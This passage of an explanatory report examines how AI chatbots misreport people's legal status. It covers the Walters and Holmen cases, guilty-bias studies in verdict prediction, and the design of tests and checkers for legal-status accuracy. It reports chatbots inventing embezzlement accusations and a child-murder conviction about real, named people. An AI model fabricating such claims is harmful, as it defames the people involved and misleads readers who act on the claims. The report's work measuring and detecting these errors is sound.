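The first was that the output did not communicate a defamatory meaning. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI warned of errors in its terms and on the screen, and, as AEI recounts, ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. Riehl also did not believe the claim, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

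The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and argued instead that releasing a product known to make things up was negligent in itself. Cason rejected this, writing that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake" (quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog). Under Walters's argument, OpenAI would be liable for every error however much care it took. Because Cason treated Walters as a public figure on this subject, he also had to show actual malice, the knowing or reckless falsehood that Keene must prove against Google. Walters had no evidence of that either.

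The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, as Georgia law requires before a court can award punitive damages.

Nobody in the case argued that the accusation was true. The ruling depended on the only reader being skeptical and the plaintiff having lost nothing, and Lambert points out that it came from a single trial court on facts unlikely to recur. The case would be different if a reader had believed the claim and acted on it. Looking back a year later, Inforrm suggests that disclaimers may also count for less as people come to trust chatbots more.

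### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT only "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", without mentioning a lawsuit as Riehl had. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), ChatGPT replied with a fabricated story in which he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been convicted and sentenced to 21 years in prison.

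The invented 21-year prison sentence was plausible, since that is the longest ordinary term in Norway. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that the story also gave the correct number and gender of Holmen's children and his correct home town. A model could get the children's number and gender right by chance, but it would be much less likely to get the town right, so it may have retained something about him. An outsider can't rule out that other details came from a real murder case. The true details made matters worse for Holmen, because a neighbor who recognized them would have more reason to believe the rest.

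On 20 March 2025 noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, filed a complaint on behalf of Holmen with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. The group argues that OpenAI broke the requirement in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European data protection law, that personal data be accurate. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model.

The Irish Data Protection Commission has led the case since at least 30 June 2025, according to noyb's case page. The page still listed the complaint as pending around November 2026, about twenty months after the filing. It does not give either regulator's position on whether OpenAI broke the law.

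According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the group says that ChatGPT stopped producing the story after an update, and links the change to the fact that the chatbot now searches the web when users ask about a person. This is plausible, since search gives the model some text to work from. But a search for a private person may return almost nothing, leaving the model with little more information than before. Holmen and noyb also worry that the false information is still in the model.

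### Counting errors in both directions

The chatbot answers about Walters and Holmen made them look worse, as did the answers in all the wrong-person cases. These cases are only weak evidence that models lean toward guilt, because a defendant whom a chatbot wrongly describes as acquitted has no reason to complain. To test for a lean, researchers have to start with cases whose outcomes they know, include both convicted and acquitted defendants, and count the errors in each direction.

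The closest existing work is on legal judgment prediction, in which a system reads the facts of a case and predicts what the court decided. Much of it uses Chinese judgments, which courts have published in large numbers. In an early study, *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, An, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested five systems that predict the charge from a description of the facts. The standard dataset contained no innocent people, so they added 462 cases that prosecutors had dropped and that law graduates judged to involve truly innocent suspects.

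Under the theory that Chinese judges generally follow, a crime needs four elements: a responsible person, a guilty state of mind, harmful conduct, and something the law protects. The researchers took 685 cases and deleted every sentence about one element, so that no charge should stand. The systems kept the original charge 57% to 92% of the time, depending on the system and the element deleted. Deleting the description of the defendant's conduct had the largest effect, but every system still kept the charge more than half the time.

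Some of those answers are defensible. If the deleted sentence gave the defendant's age, a human reader would probably assume an adult. The results of another test are harder to defend. Adding a weapon to a case of forcible seizure should change the charge to robbery. When the researchers added "armed with a knife", one system, BERT, kept the old charge in 14.5% of cases, but when they added "armed with a baton", it kept the old charge in 88%. It had apparently learned a familiar phrase rather than the legal rule. The systems tested were small specialized classifiers, much less capable than a current chatbot.

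### The False Guilty Rate and real acquittals

Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, describe this tendency as "guilty bias" and measure it with the False Guilty Rate:

False Guilty Rate = acquitted defendants whom the system predicts guilty ÷ all acquitted defendants

They also report the rate of false acquittals, the share of convicted defendants whom the system predicts not guilty. Neither rate means much alone; for example, a system that predicts not guilty for every defendant has a False Guilty Rate of zero.

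Earlier tests mostly used synthetic acquittals, made by rewriting a guilty case so that the charge fails. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 anonymized judgments from South Korean trial courts, including 2,121 acquittals and 1,291 convictions. In 1,464 of the acquittals, the court found that the offense was not established, often for lack of proof. In 431 it accepted a justification such as self-defense, and in 226 it found that the defendant was not responsible, for example because of a mental condition. Jeong and Lee found the acquittals by keyword search, so the mix is not typical of Korean acquittals.

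The OBJECTION method gives one language model two roles. It first acts as judge and decides whether the facts meet the definition of the offense. It then acts as defense lawyer and looks for reasonable doubt in the same facts, and the judge rules again after considering those arguments. If the judge does not acquit, the process repeats for justification and then for personal responsibility. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

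In one real case, a man pinned an armed attacker by the neck until police arrived, and the attacker died. The model first ruled the force excessive, because somebody had already taken the knife away. The lawyer role pointed out that the attacker was still struggling and threatening to kill, and that the defendant had called the police twice to hurry them. The model then found the act justified.

The table compares OBJECTION with a simpler prompt that uses the same three legal stages but has no defense lawyer. All the figures are for the Korean judgments.

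| Model | False Guilty Rate without the lawyer | With OBJECTION | False acquittals without the lawyer | With OBJECTION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 84.49% | 16.69% | 9.99% | 31.29% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.19% | 29.89% | 1.16% | 36.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.73% | 46.39% | 45.08% | 19.05% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.71% | 58.46% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.75% | 61.95% | Not reported | Not reported |

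The paper's headline result is a fall from 82.93% to 16.69%, but the 82.93% comes from a different system, which its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on synthetic acquittals. That system also acquitted half of the convicted defendants, so it was bad at the task. The comparison within Qwen is fairer and still shows a large drop. However, OBJECTION raised the False Guilty Rate on Llama and made almost no difference on GPT-4.1 mini.

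The results also don't show that every model leans toward guilt. Without the lawyer, Llama misjudged a larger share of the convicted defendants than of the acquitted ones. The lean can also depend on the prompt. In a test on Chinese cases with synthetic acquittals, Qwen with a plain prompt predicted guilt for 29.64% of the innocent defendants and 29.64% of the guilty ones, so its verdicts leaned toward acquittal and did not distinguish the two groups. When it had to fill in a structured form and reason through the three stages, it convicted nearly all the guilty defendants, but also 53% of the innocent ones.

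### The price in false acquittals

On the Korean judgments, OBJECTION reduced Qwen's false convictions by about 1,440 and increased its false acquittals by about 275. This looks like a good tradeoff, especially to anyone who thinks that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Jeong and Lee defend the imbalance on those grounds.

But their dataset has more acquittals than convictions, and most criminal courts convict far more often than they acquit. If a court acquits 50 of every 1,000 defendants and the two error rates carry over, Qwen would make about 42 false convictions and 95 false acquittals without the lawyer, and about 8 and 297 with OBJECTION. False convictions would fall by four fifths, but total errors would more than double. That may be acceptable for a tool that flags possible wrongful convictions for a human to check, but a chatbot that tells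 a landlord how a case ended would be wrong far more often.

Many of the new errors also contradict the model's own reasoning. Of Qwen's 404 false acquittals, 370 came at the first stage, and roughly 68% of those had reasoning that the facts met the definition of the offense but a final label of "no". Jeong and Lee report that this contradiction was much rarer in the commercial models.

Not every second opinion has the same effect as a defense lawyer's. On another Chinese dataset, replacing the defense lawyer with a neutral critic raised Qwen's False Guilty Rate from 23% to 56%. Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as a counterweight that moves the line between guilty and not guilty rather than improving the model's reasoning.

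Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, set out to correct the wrong verdicts without moving that line for everyone. They built 11,478 pairs of Chinese cases covering 261 charges. In the first case of each pair, the facts establish the charge. The second is the same case with one decisive condition changed by a language model, for instance by making the defendant too young to be responsible. Reviewers trained in criminal law checked every pair. A system passes only if it finds the charge established in the first case and not in the second.

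PROSE changes the model once, without changing the prompt. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on the two members of pairs that it had judged correctly, and used the differences to find directions from "established" toward "not established". For each training case that the model had wrongly judged guilty, they looked for a small push that would reverse the verdict after they had weakened any part of it that would also disturb correct guilty verdicts. They then calculated a limited change to the model's weights that reproduces these pushes and alters a protected set of correct answers as little as possible.

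On 1,150 test pairs, the edited Qwen3-8B had a False Guilty Rate of 8.43% and a false acquittal rate of 8.61%. The rates for GLM-4-9B were 15.04% and 10.61%. When Wang and colleagues ran OBJECTION on the same pairs, its False Guilty Rates were low, at 10.09% on Qwen and 7.65% on GLM, but it wrongly acquitted in 38.70% and 56.35% of the guilty cases. PROSE also did better than a uniform shift toward acquittal. When both corrected the same share of false guilty verdicts on Qwen, the shift overturned 17.5% of the correct guilty verdicts and PROSE overturned 8.5%.

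The results were less encouraging on cases from two other collections. The researchers removed evidence from these cases step by step until only the allegation remained. The unedited Qwen3-8B found the charge established in 85% of the texts with insufficient evidence from one collection and 63% from the other. Editing the model with PROSE lowered these rates to about 46% and 50%, but false acquittals rose from under 4% to about 14%.

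Models with ordinary fine-tuning were almost perfect on the original pairs, but they accepted 94% to 97% of the insufficient charges. Their scores still leaned strongly toward guilt when the text contained only the accusation, while PROSE's average score for such texts leaned the other way. Of all the texts tested, these accusation-only ones most resemble a newspaper's report of an arrest.

### Predicting a verdict and reporting one

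The researchers removed the outcome and made these systems supply one, with no option to answer that it was missing, so none of the systems was reporting what a court had decided. A chatbot summarizing an article about Anselm Quorrie's acquittal can read the verdict there, and if an article covers only the charge, the chatbot can say so. Wang and colleagues state that their labels do not concern a defendant's overall legal status.

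It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from the models. The Korean descriptions come from the prosecution's account, which presents the allegations as fact. When a court acquits for lack of proof, the description may not show that the evidence was weak. A person who read only that account might well predict guilt too. Jeong and Lee asked police investigators to rate the lawyer's arguments in 50 cases, but they do not report how often people given the same texts would wrongly predict a conviction. Without that comparison, a False Guilty Rate of 84% could result from a model that accepts accusations too readily or simply from a one-sided text.

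A third difficulty is that where courts convict nearly everyone who goes to trial, a system with no other information will be right most often if it guesses "guilty". In Houston, where more than half of the closed charges in the *Chronicle* sample ended in dismissal, the same guess would usually be wrong. In either place, a system should not report that guess about a named person when no source gives the outcome.

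The evidence is therefore indirect, but it is relevant to one kind of error. A chatbot that has information about a charge but not its outcome, and gives an outcome anyway, is in effect predicting a verdict from an accusation, which is close to what Jeong and Lee tested. The evidence is much less relevant to summaries of a judgment that states the verdict plainly.

### An experiment that would connect them

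A direct test could use invented defendants, who would not appear in any model's training data. Researchers would write several hundred detailed accounts of prosecutions, each with four different endings.

| How the document ends | Correct report | Error toward guilt | Error away from guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jury convicts | Convicted | A more serious offense than the jury found | "Allegedly", or still awaiting trial |
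| A jury acquits | Acquitted | Convicted, or still facing the charge | The jury proved the defendant innocent |
| The prosecutor drops the charge | Charge dismissed | Convicted, or still facing the charge | Acquitted |
| With the charge, and no outcome | Charged, outcome not given | Convicted | Acquitted, or charge dropped |

The last row is the most useful, because the model can err toward guilt or innocence, and the text favors neither. If a model invented an outcome in 50 of 500 such documents, an even split would suggest no lean. A split of 35 convictions to 15 acquittals or dismissals would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

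Each model would write a short summary of each account, answer the question "What happened to this person?", and predict the verdict from the same account with its ending removed, as in the Korean study. Researchers could then see whether the models with the highest False Guilty Rates also invent the most convictions in their summaries. They should repeat each request several times, since the error in Walters' case appeared on one day and not on the next.

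A correlation could still have some other cause, such as the general weakness of small models. PROSE edits a model's weights to change its verdicts, which offers a way to check. If the edited model also invents fewer convictions in its summaries, a shared lean toward guilt probably affects both its verdicts and its summaries. If its predictions improve but its summaries stay the same, the work on guilty bias is weak evidence about how chatbots report real cases. The test should also include documents that end in a conviction, because an edit that makes a model doubt accusations might make it write "allegedly" even about a crime that a jury has found proved.

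## Tests and automatic checks for legal-status accuracy

Two searches of research preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no benchmark, or standard set of test cases, for comparing how well models distinguish "arrested", "charged" and "convicted". Neither search covered news sites, company reports or older papers, so one may exist. The nearest published work tests whether software can find an outcome in a court file, whether a model can write a court judgment, and whether a rewritten text has dropped attributions such as "police said".

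### How a summary with the wrong status can score well

Developers often grade summaries with general-purpose scores. Older ones, such as ROUGE, count the words a summary shares with a reference text. For example, the reference text about the invented bookkeeper might be "A Kestrel County grand jury indicted Dorrit Valmeyer for forgery on 21 March 2025".

| Summary | Words also in the reference | Legal status |
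|---|---|---|
| A Kestrel County jury convicted Dorrit Valmeyer of forgery on 21 March 2025 | 11 of 13 (85%) | Wrong |
| In March 2025, grand jurors in Kestrel County accused Valmeyer of forgery | 7 of 12 (58%) | Right |

*ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models write Chinese court judgments, makes the same objection to these scores: a judgment in the correct format can score highly even with the wrong charge.

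Newer scoring methods split a summary into separate claims and check each one against the source. They should catch the word "convicted" when the source contradicts it, but the error may barely lower the score. A summary with nineteen correct claims and one wrong legal status still scores 95%.

A lost attribution is harder to catch because it need not contradict the source. "Valmeyer wrote checks to herself" and "the treasurer alleged that Valmeyer wrote checks to herself" could both be true. A strict checker would mark the first sentence as unsupported by the second, but one that looks only for contradictions would pass it. Park and colleagues ran a contradiction check on 1,445 of the ReTold-2k stories, which retell news of crimes, disasters and other harmful events, and 562 passed. In 34% of those 562, at least one judging model had still detected a distortion of who did what to whom, or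 of what caused what. Two judging models agreed on such a distortion in only 27 stories, so much of the 34% may reflect one strict judge.

These scores also measure accuracy against the source. If the source gives an outdated charge or confuses the person with a namesake who pleaded guilty, a summary that repeats the error would still get full marks. Detecting either error requires a separate court record.

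### Finding an outcome in a court file

*Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this task. GPT-4 Turbo ran five times on each of 105 Massachusetts eviction cases from 2013, which were civil, not criminal. It had to identify which of five ways each case had ended, such as a default judgment or a settlement, and was right 94.9% of the time.

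The files usually contained a document that named the outcome, such as a "Notice of Dismissal". Most errors came from cases without one, where the answer was on the docket sheet, sometimes handwritten. The model did much worse, at 68.8%, when it had to say whether the court had issued an eviction order that no later dismissal had undone. Several kinds of ruling can lead to such an order, clerks often noted the result in a margin, and some cases ended in dismissal after the court had issued one. Valmeyer's reversed conviction is difficult for the same reason, because the answer depends on the order of events. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so both figures are dated, but the gap between them shows why a test needs cases whose status has changed.

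More recent studies use criminal verdicts, though they extract what the defendant did and not the legal status. In *What Are the Facts?*, Bendová, Knap and colleagues (2025) used Gemini Flash 2.0 to find the passage in each of 400 Slovak verdicts that describes the defendant's conduct. The model returned a passage for 98.75% of the verdicts, and in 91.75% the text almost exactly matched the passage law students had marked. The five failures came from length limits or from a safety filter that blocked the text, probably because of subjects such as drugs. A test of legal status would have to count blocked verdicts separately from right and wrong answers.

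In a Slovak verdict, the passage that describes a crime may cover conduct of which the court acquitted the defendant, so finding that passage does not establish a conviction. The model found no such passage in 12% of 200 deliberately difficult verdicts. Some verdicts do not contain one, and the researchers give acquittals as an example.

*Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer study by much of the same team, in which models extracted particular details from criminal verdicts. On drink-driving cases, 52% of the values were correct with the first instructions and 70% after the researchers revised them. The human annotators also agreed with one another more under the revised instructions, so unclear questions probably caused part of the original problem. A question such as "Was she convicted?" could cause the same problem in a test of legal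 status if it didn't specify the date and the charge.

Knap and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other more than with the human answers. So a chatbot that answers "convicted" five times out of five may be repeating the same mistake.

### Turning court records into dated statuses

A test also needs correct answers to compare with the model's, and these are hard to get in large numbers. Hosseini Sereshgi and colleagues used word patterns to label events in the New Orleans court minutes. They checked 100 entries by hand and found no errors, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Their 21 labels include guilty pleas, not-guilty pleas and "found not guilty", but none covers a no-contest plea, a dismissal after prosecutors have accepted the charges, or an appeal. The researchers also left out cases with several defendants, because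 one clerk's note can combine events for different people. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removes the cases in which a model is most likely to attribute one defendant's conviction to another.

In the companion dataset, Rosen and Culotta use a single label, "trial verdict reached", for both convictions and acquittals. This may be enough for predicting the next event in a case, which is their aim, but the label cannot show whether a model has confused a conviction with an acquittal. They could not share the court records for legal and privacy reasons, so they released their code with synthetic data in the same format.

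Another approach is to infer a case's outcome from agreement among its documents. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied 102,721 American civil cases. A language model read each document and recorded whether it ended the case and who won. The researchers accepted an outcome if the model recorded it for at least 60% of the case-ending documents, and otherwise dropped the case. They did not rely on the courts' own outcome codes, which earlier research had found to be frequently wrong.

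The 60% rule guards against a single misread document but would be a poor way to establish legal status. If four documents describe Valmeyer's conviction as final and one appeal decision reverses it, 80% of the documents give a status she no longer has. The rule counts only documents after which no further proceedings are expected, but a sentencing order can look final until someone appeals. Dropping cases without agreement also tends to remove those whose status changed, and these are the most important cases for testing legal status.

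Lera and colleagues count dismissals as losses for the plaintiff, even though some follow a private settlement that isn't in the record. Recorded settlements made up 34% of their cases, compared with about two thirds in an earlier study of two federal districts. For a dismissed case, a summary that said "the plaintiff lost" would match their label but could be wrong, because the case may have settled.

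### The conviction check in ChJGBench

The closest thing to a test of legal status is one of the thirteen measures in ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese judgments, 1,022 of them criminal. The model under test receives the opening of a judgment, the charges and the facts as the court found them, then writes the court's reasoning and decision. For this measure, a second model, Qwen3-Plus, lists the charges of which the generated judgment convicts each defendant. It is instructed to leave out charges that appear only as allegations and are not adopted by the judgment.

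A fixed formula then compares each defendant's list with the real one:

score = 2 × charges in both lists ÷ (2 × charges in both lists + charges only in the model's list + charges only in the court's list)

Hu and colleagues average the scores within each case and then across cases. Eight of the nine models scored between 0.960 and 0.977, and the ninth, a specialized legal model, scored 0.468. The high scores don't show that models distinguish charges from convictions, because the input generally includes the prosecutor's charge. Where courts usually convict as charged, a model could score well by copying that charge into the judgment.

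The formula also treats very different errors alike, as an invented example shows.

| What the court decided | What the model's judgment contains | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeyer is guilty of forgery | Guilty of forgery and theft | 0.67 | Overstatement |
| Valmeyer is guilty of forgery and theft | Guilty of forgery | 0.67 | Understatement |
| Valmeyer is guilty of forgery | Valmeyer and the club's treasurer are both guilty of forgery | 1.00 | Wrong person |
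| Valmeyer is not guilty | Not guilty | 0 | None |

The third score is perfect because the formula excludes anyone who appears only in the model's answer. The last score is zero because the published rule gives zero whenever the model lists no convictions. That rule may rarely matter for Chinese criminal judgments, but it would penalize correct answers in a test that included acquittals.

The more useful part of ChJGBench is that a model extracts the legal details stated in the text and ordinary code checks whether they are correct. Qwen3-Plus averaged 99.41% accuracy over three runs on 5,000 extraction tasks covering several kinds of legal detail.

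### FACTWASH

ChJGBench checks for the wrong conviction, whereas the program described in *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) checks for lost wording. Kwon released it in August 2026 for the notes that AI assistants store about past conversations, but it can compare any rewrite with its source. The program matches each sentence of the rewrite to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, then runs seven checks. If no source sentence matches, it reports that it could not check the rewrite, which is safer than passing it.

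| Check | What it is meant to catch | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | The source denies something and the rewrite asserts it | "The jury did not find Quorrie guilty" becomes "The jury found Quorrie guilty" |
| Condition | An "if" disappears | "The judge will convict her if she breaks the conditions" becomes "The judge will convict her" |
| Hedge | An uncertain claim becomes flat | "She allegedly forged a check" becomes "She forged a check" |
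| Attribution | The person making the claim disappears | "The treasurer said she took the money" becomes "She took the money" |
| Temporal | A date disappears | "Prosecutors charged him on 4 June 2025" becomes "He faces a charge" |
| Brittle | A conclusion stays but the figures behind it go | "Two checks of $300 make $600 missing" becomes "$600 is missing" |
| Truncated | A total no longer matches the listed items | Three payments and their sum become two payments and the same sum |

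Each of the first five checks searches for words on a list. Kwon tested four of the lists on sentences that other researchers had labeled, but no suitable labels existed for the fifth list, which covers dates. In sentences from political news, 91% of the attributions flagged by the attribution list were correct, but the list found only 49% of all attributions. The negation list found 94% of explicit negations such as "not".

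Kwon's explanation is that English has a small, stable set of ways to say "not", but endless ways to attribute a claim. Adding forty terms to the lists raised the share of unusual hedges and attributions they caught from 25% to 92% on the examples Kwon was looking at. The expanded lists caught 14% on a new set written afterwards.

A language model can find hedges and attributions that a word list misses. Kwon showed Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether the sentence contained a hedge or an attribution. The model had to quote the words that made it answer yes, and the program discarded any answer whose quotation was not in the sentence. On 200 sentences, the word list found 45% of attributions and the model found 60%, with about the same precision. For hedges, the share found rose from 62% to 79%.

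The gain applies to spotting such words in isolated sentences. In the released program, the model can only withdraw or soften a warning, so it reduces false alarms but doesn't find more lost attributions. When Kwon let the model add warnings on real stored notes, it added three, all wrong.

About one in four FACTWASH warnings on notes written by AI memory systems was a false alarm. It did worse on news summaries, blocking 37.5% of the sentences that three human annotators had all judged free of errors. One reason is that a news summary can often drop an attribution such as "according to the AP" without harm.

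A version of FACTWASH that checked only sentences linking a person to a crime might give far fewer false alarms, but nobody appears to have built one.

None of the seven checks compares legal stages. "Charged with forgery" can become "convicted of forgery" without losing a date, negation or attribution. Kwon notes that a list of explicit negations misses words that carry the opposite meaning by themselves, so "acquitted" could also become "convicted" without triggering the polarity check.

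By Kwon's reasoning, this gap may be easier to close than the one for attributions. There are fairly few formal words for legal stages, so a program could list them and warn when a summary uses a word for a later stage than its source does. The Slovak study offers some support for this approach. With a few dozen stock phrases and some allowance for odd spacing, Bendová and colleagues found the description of the offense in 97% of verdicts without a language model. News writing is looser, with phrases such as "walked free" and "was cleared", and the New Orleans clerks recorded the same finding in several ways. The list would therefore need testing on the kind of text it was meant to check.

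A check for lost wording can also target the wrong kind of error. Kwon classified 29 bad notes that an extraction model had made from business emails. Of these, 27 were invented or wrongly inferred, and only two had lost a hedge, an attribution or something similar. In conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of the 20 bad notes had lost such wording. Crime reports contain many attributions, so they are probably closer to the second group.

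### Asking a model whether a summary is misleading

A simpler alternative is to show a model the source and the summary and ask it to judge them. Kwon tried this on 44 stored notes, 20 of which a human labeler had marked as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 6 of the 20, the larger Claude Sonnet 5 caught 10, and FACTWASH caught 19. The comparison favors FACTWASH because Kwon had set its thresholds using notes from the same collection. On phrasings Kwon had written to defeat a word list, Haiku caught 92% and FACTWASH caught 58%.

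The models' explanations show why they missed so many of the real notes. The models passed notes that captured "the core fact", although Kwon had asked whether a later reader would be misled. A model that does this would probably pass "Valmeyer stole from a rowing club", because the person, the act and the victim match the article.

Model judges also disagree with each other. In ReTold-2k, Park and colleagues compared pairs of judging models on changes to responsibility, such as leaving out who committed a harmful act. The pairs disagreed in 65.9% of cases on average when the judgment implicated the perpetrator, and in 2.7% when it did not.

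The contrast between 65.9% and 2.7% is probably smaller than it looks. A judge records whom a distortion affects only after detecting one, so the 65.9% seems to cover only cases that at least one judge had flagged. The 2.7% would then include the many cases that neither judge flagged. Most of the flagged cases also came from stories told by an assigned narrator, and the judges could disagree about whether the narrator's viewpoint excused a change. Claim laundering belongs to a separate group of distortions. For that group, the pairs of judges disagreed in about 36% of cases, regardless of whether the perpetrator was involved. Even that rate is too high to use a single model's verdict as the measure of legal status.

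Three of the researchers relabeled 50 cases on which the models had split, and they often disagreed too. In 32 cases, the models had disagreed about whether there was a distortion, and the researchers were unanimous on 13 of them. In the other 18, the models had disagreed about whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the distortion, and the researchers were unanimous on two. One researcher accepted 15 of the 18 changes as justified, and another accepted two. People would presumably agree more often on ordinary cases, since the models had already disagreed on all of these.

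A test of legal status can avoid much of this difficulty by asking "What stage does this summary give for the forgery charge?" instead of "Is this summary fair to Valmeyer?" The text usually contains the answer to the first question, while readers may disagree about the second. The model should quote the words it relied on, as in FACTWASH, and code should compare its answer with the court record, as in ChJGBench. The possible answers should include one for sentences such as "she stole from the club", which state guilt without naming a stage. People should still check a sample, including some summaries that the system marked correct.

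### Building a sound test

Each test item would specify a person, a charge and a date. The status of Valmeyer's forgery charge has several correct answers between March 2025 and June 2026, depending on the date, so a single case can show whether a model tracks changes in status or just repeats the most common word in the coverage.

The test cases should cover every stage from arrest to appeal, including stages that the news rarely covers. They should include guilty, no-contest and Alford pleas, deferred adjudication, dismissals, acquittals, reversals and pardons. Some people should face several charges with different outcomes. Others should appear in the case as witnesses or share a name with someone who has a criminal record. Including civil judgments and settlements would show whether a model changes "liable" to "convicted".

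Two people with legal training should each establish every status from the court's own documents, without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree because the law is unclear, as it may be about whether a deferred adjudication counts as a conviction, the test should accept either answer and record why. Published records may not be enough, since Bendová and colleagues could not match about 11% of the verdicts in an official Slovak dataset to a published text, and could match only 12% of one court's verdicts. A test built only from online records would leave out people whose records are hard to find, who may also be the people chatbots get wrong most often.

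The same questions should then go to each model under different conditions.

| What the model receives | What the condition tests |
|---|---|
| One current document that states the status | Whether rewriting changes it |
| One old document and today's date | Whether the model presents an old status as current |
| Several documents from different dates, some about a namesake | Whether it merges dates or people |
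| Only a name and a question, with web search | Whether it finds the latest status and attaches it to the right person |
| Only a name and a question, without search | What it has retained from training, and whether it invents the rest |

Invented people work well in tests where the testers supply the documents, but tests of search and recall require real cases. In the open-web condition, the testers should save every page the model retrieved so they can tell a failed search from a misread page. They should also check each person's status again on the day of the test, since a court could rule on an appeal that morning. The EBU and BBC study likewise judged answers by the facts on the day.

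Tests that use real people's names also put those people at risk, because a published list of names and old charges would be another source of accusations for search engines and future models. The testers could publish the invented cases in full and keep the real names private, much as Rosen and Culotta released synthetic records instead of the originals.

One overall score would hide the errors that matter, so the test should report at least four rates.

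| Rate | Errors counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | Answers that give a worse status than the record | All answers |
| Understatement | Answers that give a weaker status than the record | All answers |
| Outdated status | Answers that present a superseded status as current | Answers about cases whose status had changed |
| Wrong person | Answers that attach someone else's status | Answers about people with a namesake or another role in the case |

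Testers can measure errors toward guilt separately, as Jeong and Lee do for predicted verdicts with their False Guilty Rate. They should not add the four counts together, because the categories overlap. "I found no outcome" should count as correct when the supplied documents contain none. When an outcome was available, the same answer should go in a separate column with refusals, or a model that never answered would have a perfect record.

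### Two models with the same accuracy

In this example, both the cases and the results are invented. Testers ask each model to summarize 50 cases as they stood on four dates, which produces 200 summaries per model. For 100 of these summaries, the legal status had changed since at least one of the supplied articles was published. For 50, the documents also mention someone with the same name or someone with another role in the case.

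| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct status | 170 of 200 (85%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| Overstatement | 24 of 200 (12%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Understatement | 6 of 200 (3%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Outdated status | 11 of 100 (11%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |
| Wrong person | 5 of 50 (10%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

The models are equally accurate, but splitting their errors by whether the person had a standing conviction on the date in question shows whom each model's mistakes would harm.

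| Position on that date | Summaries | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing conviction | 120 | 20 overstatements, 1 understatement | 4 overstatements, 2 understatements |
| Standing conviction | 80 | 4 overstatements, 5 understatements | 2 overstatements, 22 understatements |

If every overstatement about someone without a conviction states or implies guilt, Model A does this to one such person in six and Model B to one in thirty. A landlord who screened applicants with Model A would reject many more people for crimes that no court had found they committed than one who used Model B. Model B's typical error is to write "allegedly" or something similar about a conviction that stands, which it does in more than a quarter of its summaries of such convictions. A school checking a prospective caretaker might find that error more dangerous.

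The two models have equal accuracy only because of the mix of cases. If 180 of the 200 summaries concerned people without a standing conviction and the error rates stayed the same, Model A would score 83% and Model B 92.5%. With 60 such summaries and 140 about convicted people, Model A would score 87% and Model B 77.5%. Someone could make either model score higher by choosing the cases, so a published score should always come with the number of cases at each legal stage.

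A tester could combine the errors into one total by giving each overstatement a weight. If one overstatement counts as much as five understatements, Model A's total is 126 and Model B's is 54. But the choice of five is a moral judgment, and a single weight for all overstatements is crude, because writing "convicted" about an acquitted person is much worse than writing "charged" about someone who is only under arrest. With the separate rates, a landlord, a school or a newspaper can apply its own weights.

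Some of these differences are also better supported than others. Both models summarized the same documents, so the fairest way to compare them is to count only the documents where one model overstated the status and the other did not. Jeong and Lee compare False Guilty Rates this way, using McNemar's test. If both models overstated the status in the same four documents, Model A did so alone in 20 and Model B alone in two. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 8,000 tests if the documents were independent. Each case supplies four documents, however, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

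The wrong-person result is much less certain. If the models were equally prone to this error, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur nearly half the time. A model that confused people in 2% of such summaries would still have about a 36% chance of making no such mistake in all 50. The testers would need several hundred summaries involving namesakes, witnesses and co-defendants to measure this error reliably.

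## When a wrong legal status is a false statement in law

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations, but not every wrong legal status does that. If a chatbot says someone "allegedly" committed a crime they were convicted of, they have nothing to sue over, because the error makes them look better than the record does. An error that makes someone look worse can support a claim. In American law, the result depends on how much worse the statement is than the truth, whether it was a fair report of a court case, and how careless the publisher was.

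### Substantial truth

Under the doctrine of substantial truth, a statement can contain errors and still be true enough to defeat a defamation claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court explained that minor inaccuracies don't matter if the "sting" of the statement is true. The test is whether the statement would affect a reader differently from the exact truth.

The difference between an arrest and a charge may be too small to make a report false in law. In *Rouch v. Enquirer & News* (1992), a Michigan newspaper had reported that a man had been charged with sexual assault. Police had arrested him, but prosecutors never charged him. The Michigan Supreme Court found the report substantially true, partly because ordinary readers use "charged" loosely.

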